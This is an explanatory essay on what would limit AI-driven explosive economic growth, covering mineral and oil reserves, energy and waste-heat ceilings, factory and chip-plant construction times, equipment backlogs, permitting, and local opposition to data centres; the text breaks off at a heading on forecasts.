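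Some rarer elements are harder to replace. Dysprosium helps magnets in electric motors work at high temperatures, and miners can get more of it only by digging up 50 to 100 times its mass in other rare earths. The solar design would use up known reserves of iodine and caesium by the time it supplied about 100 terawatts, five times the power the world uses now, but seawater contains plenty of iodine, and other perovskites should work without caesium. One reader of Binder's series calculated that extracting today's output of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than total economic output. Manufacturers would have to use far less of both metals.

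If the economy keeps its present techniques, oil limits its growth more tightly than metals do, because people burn most of the oil. The world has extracted about 1,570 billion barrels, and Binder estimates that about 1,500 billion more are recoverable. He also estimates that roughly a third of the oil extracted so far was used to construct the buildings and machines that now exist. On that basis, building and running an economy twice the present size would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, and one five times the present size would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion.

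*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) uses IEA figures that put remaining oil resources at about 6,200 billion barrels, four times Binder's number, though much of that might be too costly to extract. By Binder's figures for consumption, the extra oil would allow only one or two more doublings. Natural gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times its present size. Coal would last much longer, and factories can turn it into liquid fuel, but burning so much of it would be disastrous for the climate. An economy that ran short of oil could also switch to electricity and keep growing, though more slowly with present solar panels.

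### Comparisons with fast-breeding animals

In their note for Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar use biology to estimate the maximum speed of growth. Some bacteria double within hours, but they may be too simple to model machines that could rebuild a modern economy, so Davidson and Hadshar look at the fastest-breeding animals with brains. In good conditions, fruit flies can double their number in days and rats in about six weeks. They conclude that the number of robots might eventually double in days or weeks.

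Animals show that complicated, self-directed objects can multiply this fast, but they don't have to produce their own food. A fruit fly larva eats sugar and protein that a plant has already made from sunlight, air and water. A rat population that doubles every six weeks soon outgrows its food supply. Robots, by contrast, would have to expand their mines, smelters and power stations as fast as their own number. Algae are a fairer comparison because they build themselves from raw materials using sunlight, and some double every couple of hours. But as Binder points out, algae cannot generate electricity, form large rigid structures or move energy over long distances.

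Davidson and Hadshar also ask whether robots could become that quick to build before the Earth could support no more of them. If a robot used 100 watts, like a human body, 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 100 trillion robots. That is a billion times the number of humanoid robots made so far. The two researchers extend the pattern of falling costs in other industries to a billionfold increase and find that the doubling time would fall from one year to a few days on their most cautious assumption, a few hours on their middle one, and less than a second on their most optimistic one.

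No factory could build a copy of itself in a second, so the pattern must stop holding before that point, but the calculation cannot show where. Davidson and Hadshar warn that factories or infrastructure might improve more slowly than robots and hold the robots back. The biological comparison makes doubling in weeks seem less absurd, but Binder's solar calculation is better evidence because it counts the materials and energy the machines would need.

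Very small machines would have many of the same requirements. If they stored power overnight and sent it across a continent, they would still need batteries and conductors, and Binder expects doubling times of weeks. He cannot rule out doubling times of several days if the machines used all their power where they collected it.

### Sunlight, waste heat and the remaining doublings

Energy use cannot grow for long on one planet, however fast it grows. Each year the world uses about 633 exajoules (an exajoule is a billion billion joules), and the Earth intercepts about 5.5 million exajoules of sunlight. Nachtrieb, of MIT, and Smith, of the space company Blue Origin, calculate from these numbers that energy use could grow by a factor of about 8,600, or a little over 13 doublings, before it equaled the sunlight the Earth intercepts.

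That limit assumes that people capture all the sunlight and convert it perfectly. Binder's panels capture much less. If they covered all land, they would deliver about 6,000 terawatts, which is 300 times present energy use, or about eight doublings. Electric motors waste less energy than engines, so the economy might double once more than this comparison suggests.

Nuclear fusion would avoid the sunlight limit. The oceans contain enough deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, for fusion to supply more than 20 million times as much energy as all remaining fossil fuels and uranium. But almost all the energy people use ends up as heat, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. The power a body radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. If the Earth absorbs sunlight at the rate $P_a$, the extra heat that warms it from $T_0$ to $T$ is

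$$D = P_a\left[\left(\frac{T}{T_0}\right)^4 - 1\right]$$

Nachtrieb and Smith find that energy use could grow about 22,000-fold, or 14 doublings, before waste heat raised the planet's temperature to the boiling point of water. Energy use would have to stop growing much earlier for people to live with the heat. Extra heat equal to 4% to 5% of what the Earth now absorbs from the Sun would warm it by 3 °C. That much heat is roughly 270 times present energy use, or eight doublings. The actual limit would be lower, because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat.

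The table shows how long it would take to reach each limit if energy use grew as fast as output.

| Limit | Doublings left | At 3% a year | At 30% a year | Doubling every 16 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waste heat warms the Earth by 3 °C | 8 | 190 years | 21 years | 4 months |
| Binder's panels cover all land | 8 | 190 years | 22 years | 4 months |
| People use all sunlight reaching the Earth | 13 | 310 years | 35 years | 7 months |
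| Waste heat boils water | 14 | 340 years | 38 years | 8 months |

Nachtrieb and Smith reach the boiling limit in 67 years because they assume that energy use grows at a continuous rate of 0.15 per year. Electricity use by data centres has recently grown at that rate, but data centres used only about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, so their growth is a poor guide to total energy use. The number of times energy use can double before reaching the limit does not depend on the assumed growth rate.

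Efficiency gains would postpone the limits only slightly during a boom. If energy intensity fell by 2% a year for 20 years, the same energy would support about 1.5 times as much output, or a little more than half a doubling. Collecting sunlight in space would provide far more energy, but any used on Earth would still become heat. At Binder's growth rate of 0.59 per year, waste heat from fusion or solar power from space would warm the Earth by 3 °C in less than ten years.

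## Records of how long construction and equipment take

A half-built factory ties up steel, machinery and labour but produces nothing. This delay has little effect on growth at today's rates, but it becomes one of the tightest limits in an economy that could otherwise double within months.

### How waiting slows growth

In an economy growing at a continuous rate $g$, resources put to work at once would multiply by $e^{g\tau}$ in $\tau$ years, so capital that takes $\tau$ years to start producing costs $e^{g\tau}$ times as much. A one-year wait adds 3% to the cost when $g$ is 0.03 per year and 120% when $g$ is 0.79.

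The extra cost slows growth, and slower growth makes waiting cheaper, so the two have to be worked out together. *Optimal Control in Infinite Dimensional Spaces and Economic Modeling* (2025) describes the simplest case, the model $Y = AK$ with a fixed delay before each investment becomes productive. If people reinvest all output and the economy would grow at $g_0$ without any delay, its growth rate solves

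$$g\,e^{g\tau} = g_0$$

Binder's rate at emergency intensity, after paying for robots and computing, is 0.79. A one-year delay on all capital lowers it to about 0.49, so yearly growth falls from 120% to 63%. The table shows the result for other delays and for two faster economies.

| Growth rate without delay | 3 months | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.79 per year | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
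| 2 per year | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| 20 per year | 5.3 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 1.3 |

With a one-year delay, equipment that is 25 times as productive makes growth only about 4.5 times as fast. Better technology therefore adds less and less to growth unless it also shortens the delay.

Buildings usually take longer than equipment, so *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives them separate delays. A delay of one year for buildings and six months for equipment lowers the rate from 0.79 to 0.54. A two-year delay for buildings lowers it to 0.46.

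These delays are shorter than the time from groundbreaking to opening because builders spend the money gradually. Binder assumes that the average delay is half the construction time, and American data roughly support this. Private non-residential projects worth at least $100 million take 28 months on average, and builders have spent half the money after about 13 months, according to Census Bureau figures. The median dollar is therefore spent about 15 months before completion.

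### Factories and chip plants

American factories worth at least $100 million that opened in 2024 and 2025 took an average of 27.7 months to build, and those worth $10–100 million took 18.4, according to the Census Bureau's *Average Number of Months from Start to Completion for Private Nonresidential Construction*. Construction times have hardly changed in a generation. *The Facts About Time* (Koeva Brooks, 2000) found that new plants took about two years to build in most industries.

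Projects in India take longer. Fernandes and Rigato (2025), in *K Wasn't Built in a Day*, studied steel plants, canals, airport terminals and other large projects there and found that they took a median of 2.5 years and an average of 3.5. One in ten took a decade or more. A project ten times as large took about 50% longer, so a country trying to grow quickly might build several small plants instead of one big one, provided they did not cost much more to run.

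Chip plants are among the hardest factories to build, but they don't take unusually long to build. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey 2021) compared 635 chip plants built on new sites between 1990 and 2020. They took an average of 682 days, a little under two years, to go from the start of construction to the start of production. The average was 584 days in Japan and 736 in the Americas.

Countries that built more plants tended to get faster. China built 75 in the 2000s and 95 in the 2010s, and its average construction time fell from 747 days to 675. The United States built 55 in the 1990s and only 22 in the 2010s, and its average rose from 665 days to 918. Practice plausibly made builders faster, although slow construction may also have driven companies away.

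Exyte, which has worked on nearly 300 chip plants, also attributes faster construction to experience. One of its executives told Semiconductor Digest that a plant takes 38 months in the United States, from permits and design to the first wafers, but about 20 in Taiwan, where crews can work from much less detailed drawings because they do the work every day. Exyte also blames slow American permits and the lack of round-the-clock construction, according to Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC had labour problems and unfamiliar contractors at its first plant in Arizona. It now hopes later plants there will take about two years to build, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly speed up fab building in the US*.

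### What made the records possible

The best-known recent record is for Tesla's car factory in Shanghai. *The AI Industrial Explosion* says that Tesla built it in 168 days and treats six months as current best practice. But those are working days, counted from permits to the power connection, according to Bloomberg Businessweek's *Elon Musk Set Up His Shanghai Gigafactory in Record Time* (2019). With a five-day week, that is nearly eight months. Tesla broke ground in January 2019 and began trial production in October. It delivered the first cars on 30 December, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Tesla's Shanghai Gigafactory marks 3m vehicle production milestone* (2024).

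Nine months is still about a third of the American average. Tesla got land, approvals and loans from state-owned banks unusually quickly, which an analyst quoted by Bloomberg Businessweek saw as a sign of strong support from Beijing. Tesla had also already made the same car in California, so it did not have to develop the product and the factory at the same time. The main building of the second phase took less than five months, according to PMI's *Most Influential Projects 2020* (2020).

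Repetition shortened construction times even more in wartime shipbuilding. The first Liberty ships took American yards about eight months each. By the middle of the war the average was about six weeks, because the yards built one standard design from large prefabricated sections. One yard assembled a ship in under five days as a publicity exercise, with most of the parts ready beforehand.

Other records depended on taking resources from elsewhere. In 2020 the Chinese city of Wuhan built hospitals within weeks by bringing in workers and machinery from across the country and working day and night. A whole economy can't expand that way, because all its projects would need the same workers and machinery at once.

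Typical times for other kinds of project vary widely. The times in the table below run from the start of construction to first operation unless noted.

| Project | Usual time | Fast case |
|---|---|---|
| Large AI data centre | 1–3 years | xAI in Memphis: 122 days |
| Gas power station | 2–3 years | Three Egyptian plants with 14.4 gigawatts in total: about 28 months |
| Nuclear reactor | 6–10 years | Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6, Japan: 39 months from first concrete to first power |
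| Long transmission line | 2–4 years, often 10 with approvals | Changji–Guquan, China, over 3,000 km: about 3 years |

Solar farms usually take about a year or less to build, which would be a reason to choose them when speed matters, even though they need more capital than gas plants. Transmission could be a harder problem, because a solar farm far from its customers is of little use until the line is ready. Factories could avoid part of that wait by moving next to the power supply.

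### Speed is partly a choice

Construction times also depend on how much builders will pay for speed. During the Second World War, crews worked around the clock to build the Pentagon, which cost $63 million instead of the planned $35 million. Fernandes and Rigato cite this as an example of paying more to build faster, although design changes may explain part of the overrun.

Fernandes and Rigato's main evidence comes from a squeeze on credit in India. From 2015 the central bank audited commercial banks and made them set aside more money against bad loans, so they lent less. Firms that depended on the affected banks started fewer projects but finished existing ones sooner. If a firm's exposure was one standard deviation higher, its projects were 6% more likely to be completed in any given period. Fernandes and Rigato propose that firms short of credit hurry projects that are nearly done because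 they value early income more.

The effect is small, and it comes from firms under financial pressure rather than firms in a boom. But fast growth would give builders a far stronger reason to hurry. At an interest rate of 5%, it is worth paying up to about 3% extra to cut the average wait by six months. In an economy growing at 0.59 per year, it is worth paying up to 34% extra. Present construction times are therefore a poor guide to the shortest possible ones, because hardly anyone today has reason to pay for that much speed.

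Faster construction would raise costs steeply at some point. Forethought estimates that doubling the number of robots in five months would mean building factories in weeks instead of one to two years. That would be very expensive and might not be possible without new technology. Doubling the number every two years would probably add little cost.

### Queues for turbines, transformers and chip-making machines

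A new plant also needs equipment, and some of the most important items had long waiting times in 2025. Buyers waited up to seven years for large gas turbines, about two and a half years for large power transformers, and roughly 12 to 18 months for chip-making machines that use extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes those machines, and it shipped 44 of them in 2024. VerWey notes that each one fills 40 freight containers.

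Most of the wait for a transformer is time spent in the order queue. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts production time at three months, about a tenth of the delivery time. Ships and airliners take about a year to produce, after a backlog of several years. Binder therefore counts only production time.

That is right for an economy already growing at its maximum balanced rate, where transformer factories expand as fast as everything else, but it is too optimistic for the first few years of a boom. Suppose orders for transformers suddenly rise to twice what factories can make, and new factories take two years to build. By the time the new factories open, the backlog equals two years of the old output. If they double production, a new customer still waits a year, and the wait stays that long until orders fall or capacity rises again.

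Suppliers may also choose not to expand. Three companies make most large gas turbines, and the boom around 2000 left them with too many factories when orders collapsed, so they have increased production only cautiously since 2024. AI could speed up the work on a turbine without reducing the risk of another collapse in orders. Customers could reduce that risk by paying in advance or guaranteeing orders, as the American government did for munitions in the war.

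### Why construction has not become more productive

Robots would be taking over construction work, where productivity has a poor record. Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson found in *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector* (2023) that value added per construction worker was about 40% lower in 2020 than in 1970, while output per worker in the American economy as a whole roughly doubled. Construction productivity has also been weak in many other rich countries.

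Goolsbee and Syverson tested whether this could be because official price indices miss improvements in buildings and so understate output. They counted homes instead, and found that the number built per worker had also stagnated or fallen, even after allowing for houses getting bigger. Bad price data can't explain that result, although the count still misses better insulation and wiring.

They found two other signs of a real problem. Builders had become worse at turning a given amount of materials into finished buildings, and American states with more productive builders did not gain a larger share of construction, although in most industries efficient producers take business from inefficient ones. Other economists blame land-use rules, which keep projects small and local and so prevent builders from growing large enough to invest in machinery and standard designs.

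How much automation would help construction depends on why the industry stagnated. If it stagnated because it relies on manual work in places that are hard to mechanise, capable robots would remove the main obstacle. If it stagnated because every site has its own design and rules, robots would face the same conditions and waste much of their time too. The long decline is also mainly in output per worker, which would matter less once robots made labour cheap. The evidence on wasted materials is more worrying, since materials would still cost money.

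### The AI data-centre boom as a test

Since 2024 the AI industry has tried to expand about as fast as its funding allows. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta raised their combined capital spending by roughly two thirds in 2025, to around $400 billion, most of it for data centres and the chips in them.

Physical capacity seems to have grown at a similar pace. The total computing power of Nvidia's chips has been doubling every ten months, which is growth of about 130% a year. The chips also do about 40% more work per unit of energy each year, so a rough estimate is that their need for electricity has risen by 65% a year. That is slightly faster than the 63% that the delay formula gives for an economy with a one-year wait on all capital.

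This shows that a large modern industry can grow at an explosive rate for several years despite long construction times. It is weaker evidence that a whole economy could do the same. Data centres use only a small share of the world's electricity, so AI companies could buy transformers, generators and electricians' time that would otherwise have gone to other industries. A whole economy expanding at once could not divert these resources from other industries.

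Shortages still appeared, moving from one input to another. In 2023 and 2024 the worst shortage was in the advanced packaging that joins AI processors to their memory. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, acknowledged that by late 2025 the company had chips it could not plug in because it lacked finished buildings with power. Memory chips then ran short, and their prices rose steeply.

Delays also get longer as projects get larger. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts the wait at about zero for a developer that spends less than $30 million, because it can rent existing chips. A developer that needs tens of thousands of chips has to order them and wait for delivery. Still larger projects need new data centres and, eventually, new chip plants, which take years. The delay formula leaves out this effect because it treats $\tau$ as fixed. An economy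 can begin a boom with spare equipment and short waits, then slow down once the spare equipment is in use.

The large data centre built fastest is xAI's in Memphis, which had 100,000 Nvidia chips running 122 days after work began. xAI saved time by using an empty appliance factory instead of putting up a new building, and by bringing in portable gas turbines instead of waiting for a full grid connection. The supply of empty factories and spare turbines is limited, so this approach would not work for each successive doubling of output.

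### What robots and better planning could shorten

Cutting idle time is the easiest way to speed up construction. A site whose crew works 40 hours a week is empty three quarters of the time. Exyte says that a large chip plant takes 30 to 40 million hours of work, according to Semiconductor Digest. Semiconductor Engineering's *Building Smarter, Better Fabs* cites an estimate of 6,000 to 8,000 workers. If each person works 2,000 hours a year, 7,000 people would need two and a half years to do 35 million hours of work. The same number of robots working at the same pace without a break would need seven months.

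More robots would shorten this further, but only until they got in each other's way or ran out of tasks that could be done in parallel. Walls can't go up until the foundations are laid, and machines can't be installed until there is a roof. In *Rapid Construction Techniques*, the writer Austin Vernon imagines crews of about 100 robots building houses, and expects inspectors and customers who change their minds to become the bottlenecks. There would be about 200 times fewer active sites at a time, so a city could give each crew its own inspector or check the work by video.

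Faster planning would save less time unless other steps speed up too. McKinsey's *Revolutionizing semiconductor fab operations with AI* estimates that AI scheduling could bring a chip plant into production two months earlier, a saving of 5% to 10% on the times Exyte gives. In *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, an engineer who works on chip yields expects far more capable AI to plan plants ten times as fast and do engineers' work 100 to 1,000 times as fast, but still doubts that chip production would speed up much. If office work took up a quarter of a project, doing it instantly would shorten the project by only a quarter.

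Chemistry and physics limit how fast some steps can go. Concrete and the heat-resistant linings of furnaces need time to harden, and chemical plants have to condition their catalysts before full production. An advanced chip spends about 90 days in the factory, and engineers need many batches to find out why some chips fail. Binder leaves hardening times unchanged but assumes AI could make most production cycles three times as fast. That seems optimistic for chips, because each wafer goes through hundreds of steps in a fixed order.

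Few of these steps take more than a few months, so they can't explain why a factory takes two years to build. But they add up along a supply chain. If ore takes a month to become metal, the metal two months to become parts, and the parts three months to become a machine, then a mine's extra output takes six months to reach a new factory, no matter how quickly robots build the factory. Stocks of parts can make up for this delay for a while, but a growing economy has to keep enlarging them.

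An engineer who read *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggests making everything smaller, since most industrial processes would run about five times as fast at a fifth of the size. The engineer estimates that a miniature economy could double in five weeks and then build full-sized machines. Ovens and electric motors do not speed up this way, and nobody has tested the idea on anything like a complete supply chain.

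Binder expects robot crews to build factories in three to six months. For his main result of 0.59 per year, he more cautiously assumes an average wait of six months for buildings, which corresponds to about a year of construction. That is longer than Tesla needed in Shanghai but less than half the American average for large factories. With today's American average wait of about 15 months, his table implies a rate roughly 15% lower, or about 0.5 per year. Growth would still be about 65% a year before consumption.

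An economy that doubled every month would double three times during a three-month wait, so each unit of capital would cost eight times as much as it would without the wait. For growth to continue at that pace, equipment would have to produce its own value in about five and a half days. Even Binder's thin solar panels, with storage and a long-distance line, need more than ten days to generate as much energy as was used to build the system. An economy could double monthly only if it built most of its factories in weeks.

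## Evidence on permits, regulation and public opposition

Most of the construction times above start when work begins on site. A large project usually needs several approvals before then, and in rich countries getting them can take longer than building the project. Governments can shorten this wait by changing their rules, but they can also extend it indefinitely.

### The steps before construction

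A developer usually needs permission to use the land for industry, permits for air pollution and water use, and a connection to the electricity grid. In the United States, a project that needs federal land, money or permits must also go through environmental review under a 1970 law, the National Environmental Policy Act. Routine projects need very little review, those likely to have significant effects need a full environmental impact statement, and the rest need a short assessment. For a full statement, the agency announces the review, publishes a draft, collects public comments, publishes a final version and makes its decision. Opponents can sue afterwards, and a judge can halt the project until the agency corrects its review.

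The threat of a lawsuit also slows projects that nobody challenges. Some early impact statements had fewer than ten pages, but the median final statement later reached 447. The statements grew largely because agencies feared litigation, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Federal Permitting Under FAST-41*. In 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer more to agencies on what a review has to cover, which should weaken the incentive to write such long statements.

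The median environmental impact statement finished in 2024 took 2.2 years, down from 3.6 years in 2019, according to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025). Some took far longer, including 15 that took 13 to 14 years. These figures include periods when nobody was working on the review. Only about 1% of federal environmental reviews involve an impact statement, but an industrial boom would need many of the large mines and long power lines that require one.

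Connecting to the grid often takes longer. The developer of a power plant applies to the grid operator, which studies whether existing lines can carry the extra power and works out how much the developer must pay for upgrades. The two then sign a connection agreement. *Queued Up* (Rand, Manderlink and colleagues, 2025) found that the median plant completed in 2024 started operating 55 months after its developer applied, compared with 36 months in 2015 and 22 in 2008. More than half of the 2024 plants in the sample were in Texas, where connections are usually faster, so the typical wait elsewhere was probably longer. The 55 months include construction and the search for customers, so regulation accounts for only part of the wait.

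Of the capacity that developers applied to connect to the grid between 2000 and 2019, only 13% was operating by the end of 2024, and developers had withdrawn 77%. When one developer drops out, the grid operator may have to repeat its studies for others, so speculative applications can delay projects that developers seriously intend to build.

Different connection rules can save a lot of time. Texas lets plants connect before it has upgraded the wider grid, and tells them to cut output when lines are full. Developers there wait about 23 months for a connection agreement, compared with 35 months for a similar type of connection in other regions. Plants below 20 megawatts get agreements in 12 to 18 months, while larger ones need about 30, which is another reason to build many small plants when speed matters.

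### Comparisons with China and Europe

Tesla signed an agreement with Shanghai in July 2018 to build a factory there and broke ground six months later. It announced a factory near Berlin in November 2019 and received the final environmental permit 28 months later, in March 2022. The first cars left the German factory that same month, because provisional permits had let Tesla build while officials reviewed the application. If they had refused the final permit, Tesla would have had to clear the site.

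Chinese law gives officials 60 days to decide on a full environmental report after they receive it, though developers also need time to prepare the report. Since 2023, European Union law has limited the approval process for most onshore wind and solar projects to two years, or one year in areas governments have selected in advance.

Slow permits explain only part of the 18-month gap between chip plants in the United States and Taiwan, where crews also have more practice.

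### How approval times affect growth

Suppose every new plant needs three years of approvals and one year of building. If firms apply for each expansion only after finishing the last one, capacity doubles every four years. The table compares this with other ways of applying.

| When firms apply | Time per doubling | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| After finishing the previous doubling | 4 years | 19% |
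| The same, but three one-year approvals run in parallel | 2 years | 41% |
| Every year, for as much capacity as they already have | 2.2 years | 38% |
| Every year, for the capacity they will need three years later | 1 year | 100% |

In the last case, approvals cause no delay once the boom is under way. A project waiting for a permit, unlike a half-built factory, ties up hardly any steel or machinery, so a long but predictable wait need not lower the maximum growth rate. The wait would still delay the start of the boom, unless firms already had approved sites.

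But applying early enough would be hard. If capacity doubled every year, the plants awaiting approval would have 14 times the capacity of all existing plants. At the end of 2024, the American grid queue held less than twice the capacity of existing power plants, and several operators had already stopped accepting or processing new applications while they dealt with the backlog. AI could make the technical studies much faster, but it could not speed up public hearings and court cases as much. Firms would also have to predict what they would want to build three years later, when a design might be out of date.

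Governments can reduce this problem by reviewing a region or a technology before anyone proposes a particular project. CATF's *NEPA insights* (2026) found that American reviews of low-carbon energy projects were faster when they built on an earlier, broader review. But CATF did not count the time the broader reviews took, and only about 12% of the reviews it studied were part of this two-stage system.

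### Recent reforms

The United States has tightened the time limits on environmental review. Congress set a two-year limit for full environmental impact statements in 2023. In 2025 it offered developers a one-year limit if they paid 125% of the review's cost, according to the *NEPA EIS Dashboard*. Under emergency procedures, the Interior Department can approve some energy and mineral projects in less than 28 days, according to the White House's *Trump Administration NEPA Reforms* (2026). The department completed one shorter assessment in 14 days, according to E&E News' *Mixed results for Trump's fossil energy permitting sprint*. It also plans to finish full statements, which usually take about two years, within a month.

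The faster federal reviews exclude wind and solar power, although solar farms are among the quickest power plants to build (Gerard, 2026, *The Two Speeds of NEPA Review at Burgum's DOI*). Federal reforms also leave local land-use rules in place. Grid operators have changed their procedures, for example by requiring larger deposits and studying projects in groups. By June 2026, more than 22% of the capacity in American interconnection queues had an approved agreement. S&P Global considers this an early sign that the changes are working (*US Interconnection Queues See Natural Gas Surge as Renewables' Share Declines*, 2026).

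### Two emergencies

Germany had no terminal for importing liquefied natural gas when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The government announced within days that it would build some, and the first opened at Wilhelmshaven in December, less than ten months later. A special law let officials skip the environmental impact assessment, shortened the period for public objections and sent lawsuits directly to the highest administrative court. A conventional terminal on land takes around five years to plan and build, but part of the four-year saving came from using an existing ship as the main part of the terminal. Germany only had to charter the ship and build a jetty and a pipeline.

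Covid vaccine developers saved time mainly by overlapping steps. Companies combined trial phases and prepared mass production before they knew whether their vaccines worked, and governments ordered doses in advance. Pfizer and BioNTech began testing their vaccine on people in April 2020, and Britain authorised it in early December. The previous record, for a mumps vaccine in the 1960s, was about four years. American regulators decided on the application in three weeks instead of the usual six months to a year, but this explains only a small part of the difference. Regulators still required a large trial, and the American agency wanted at least two months of safety data for half of the participants.

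In both cases, most people agreed that there was an emergency and that the project would help end it. A boom in factories and data centres might not have such support.

### Opposition to data centres

Resistance to the AI industry's construction boom has grown rapidly. In August 2025, St. Charles, Missouri, became one of the first American cities to ban new data centres for a year, according to KBIA's *Temporarily banning data centers draws interest from some state, local officials* (2026). Aton's *Coming to a county near you* (2026) reports that a year later, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction. Residents object mainly to higher electricity bills, water use, noise and pollution.

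Two of the largest states then restricted new data centres. In July 2026 New York stopped issuing some environmental permits for data centres able to use 50 megawatts or more. The governor expects the pause to last about a year, but the order has no fixed end date, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). In August the governor of Texas ordered a halt to new grid connections for data centres until regulators had audited them. Large users, mostly data centres, had asked for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state's record demand, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026). The Texas order exempts projects that supply their own power, as Jacobs notes in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*.

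Voters have mostly supported limits on data centres. By the day after the November 2026 elections, Americans had voted on 47 local measures about data centres that year, and 46 of the results favoured tighter control (Greenwood, 2026, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*). Boise, Idaho, adopted a pause a week after the election, although nobody had applied to build a very large data centre there.

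Developers cancelled at least $260 billion of data center projects after local opposition in the first nine months of 2026, half of it in the third quarter, according to Heatmap figures in Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that the research firm Relae counted 16 cancellations worth $64 billion in the third quarter, about half of Heatmap's figure for that quarter.

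The largest technology companies still expected to spend more than $800 billion on data centres and AI in 2026. Even if developers would otherwise have spent the entire $260 billion that year, and none of them built elsewhere, total spending would have been only about a third higher. The real effect was probably much smaller, because large projects take several years and developers can build elsewhere. Many pauses also exempt existing projects. The pause in Pima County, Arizona, does not cover the two projects that residents had complained about, according to TechRadar's *US counties are desperately trying to stop data centers from taking over* (2026). Elsewhere, local governments have withdrawn pauses after developers sued, according to Mondaq's *Using Temporary Pauses To Develop Permanent Regulation*.

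The change in public opinion may matter more than the cancellations so far. In an August 2026 poll by Heatmap and Embold Research, 75% of Americans said they would oppose a data centre near their home. A year earlier, they were roughly evenly split. Data centres still take up little land and use a small share of the country's electricity. An economy that doubled its mines, factories and power lines every year or two would affect far more people. Some of them might accept the construction in return for lower bills or a share of the profits, but such offers have not yet stopped the opposition.

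### Could regulation prevent explosive growth?

Erdil and Besiroglu describe several ways governments could hold back AI. Governments could restrict the largest training runs, which need data centres too big to hide. They could require human supervision in hospitals and courts, which would keep people as a bottleneck there. They could also interpret copyright law so strictly that AI companies lacked training data. According to Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, the two researchers consider regulation one of the strongest objections to explosive growth, but still think it is unlikely to prevent such growth.

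Their first reason is that training an AI system to a given level takes less computing power over time. They cite estimates that better algorithms halve the amount needed every 9 to 16 months. At that rate, the same result would take between about 1/20 and 1/250 of the original computing power after six years, so regulators would have to monitor many more computers to enforce the same limit. Their second reason is that AI could multiply output and give a country a decisive military advantage, so governments would be reluctant to restrict it for long while their rivals did not.

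The economist Samuel Hammond is more sceptical. In *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), he argues that present institutions could not cope with such rapid change, so predicting explosive growth also means predicting "massive property rights violations" and a change of institutional regime. He is not reassured by China's growth of 10% a year, because China started from a much lower base.

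Hammond does not calculate how much growth today's institutions could support. Most American institutions survived three years of 17% to 19% growth during the Second World War, but Americans accepted government control of industry because they were at war.

Erdil and Besiroglu's first reason applies better to software than to factories, because people can copy an AI model or run it in secret but can't hide a steelworks or a transmission line. A government that could no longer control AI models could still refuse permits for the mines and power stations that an industrial boom would need.

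The data-centre dispute counts against the second reason. American politicians often describe AI as a race with China, and the federal government has tried to speed up construction, yet New York, Texas and dozens of local governments imposed pauses. Local officials answer to residents who live with a project's drawbacks, while most of the military benefit goes to the country as a whole. A more serious threat from abroad could lead the federal government to override them, as it did in the war.

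Governments can repeal their own rules, so regulation limits the likely growth rate without changing how fast factories and machines could multiply. Some delays would remain under almost any rules, such as the months it takes to see whether a new drug harms people.

### Nuclear power and other precedents

Nuclear power shows that restrictions can last for decades. World nuclear generation grew by about 24% a year in the 1970s and 11% a year in the 1980s, but has grown by only about 1% a year since 1990. After the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986, regulators demanded more safety features, often while plants were under construction, and several countries stopped building reactors. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, during an energy crisis.

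Regulation was one reason nuclear construction slowed. Growth in electricity demand also slowed, and utilities could build coal and gas plants more cheaply. France, which had little coal or gas of its own, kept building reactors after the 1973 oil crisis and got about three quarters of its electricity from them by 1990. China has recently approved about ten reactors a year, but nuclear power still supplies only around 5% of its electricity because other sources have expanded faster. Restricting nuclear power cost countries little because they had other ways to generate electricity, but giving up AI that could do nearly all human work would cost them much more.

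Erdil and Besiroglu therefore think nuclear weapons are a better comparison, because arms control has not stopped their spread. It has limited that spread, since only nine countries have nuclear weapons eighty years after the first test. But nine large countries without restrictions on AI would be more than enough for fast growth in world output.

Other restrictions failed because production moved elsewhere. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England banned exports of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers to keep its industrial technology. Erdil and Besiroglu report that smugglers took out machines, blueprints and workers anyway, and England repealed the bans. France banned hydraulic fracturing in 2011 and New York banned it in 2014, but drilling in Texas and a few other states more than doubled American oil production between 2008 and 2019.

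A few permissive countries could have a similar effect on world growth. Suppose countries with 5% of world output allowed a boom and grew by 80% a year, while the rest of the world grew by 3%. World growth would be only about 7% in the first year, but it would pass 30% in the sixth. Carolina Journal's *Local data center moratoriums may carry statewide consequences* reports that state legislators in North Carolina use a version of this argument against local moratoriums on data centres, warning that the centres will go to Virginia or overseas.

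But the permissive countries would need supplies from the others, especially at first. The Dutch government, for example, has not let ASML sell its most advanced chip-making machines to China. Countries that wanted to prevent a boom elsewhere could withhold such equipment until someone else learned to make it, as China is already trying to do.

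## Forecasts by economists, AI researchers and forecasters

Anyone who forecasts growth has to weigh bottlenecks, construction times and politics together, and guess how soon capable AI will arrive. Most economists who have made such forecasts expect growth of a few per cent a year, even if AI outperforms people at most tasks by 2030.

### A survey of economists and AI experts

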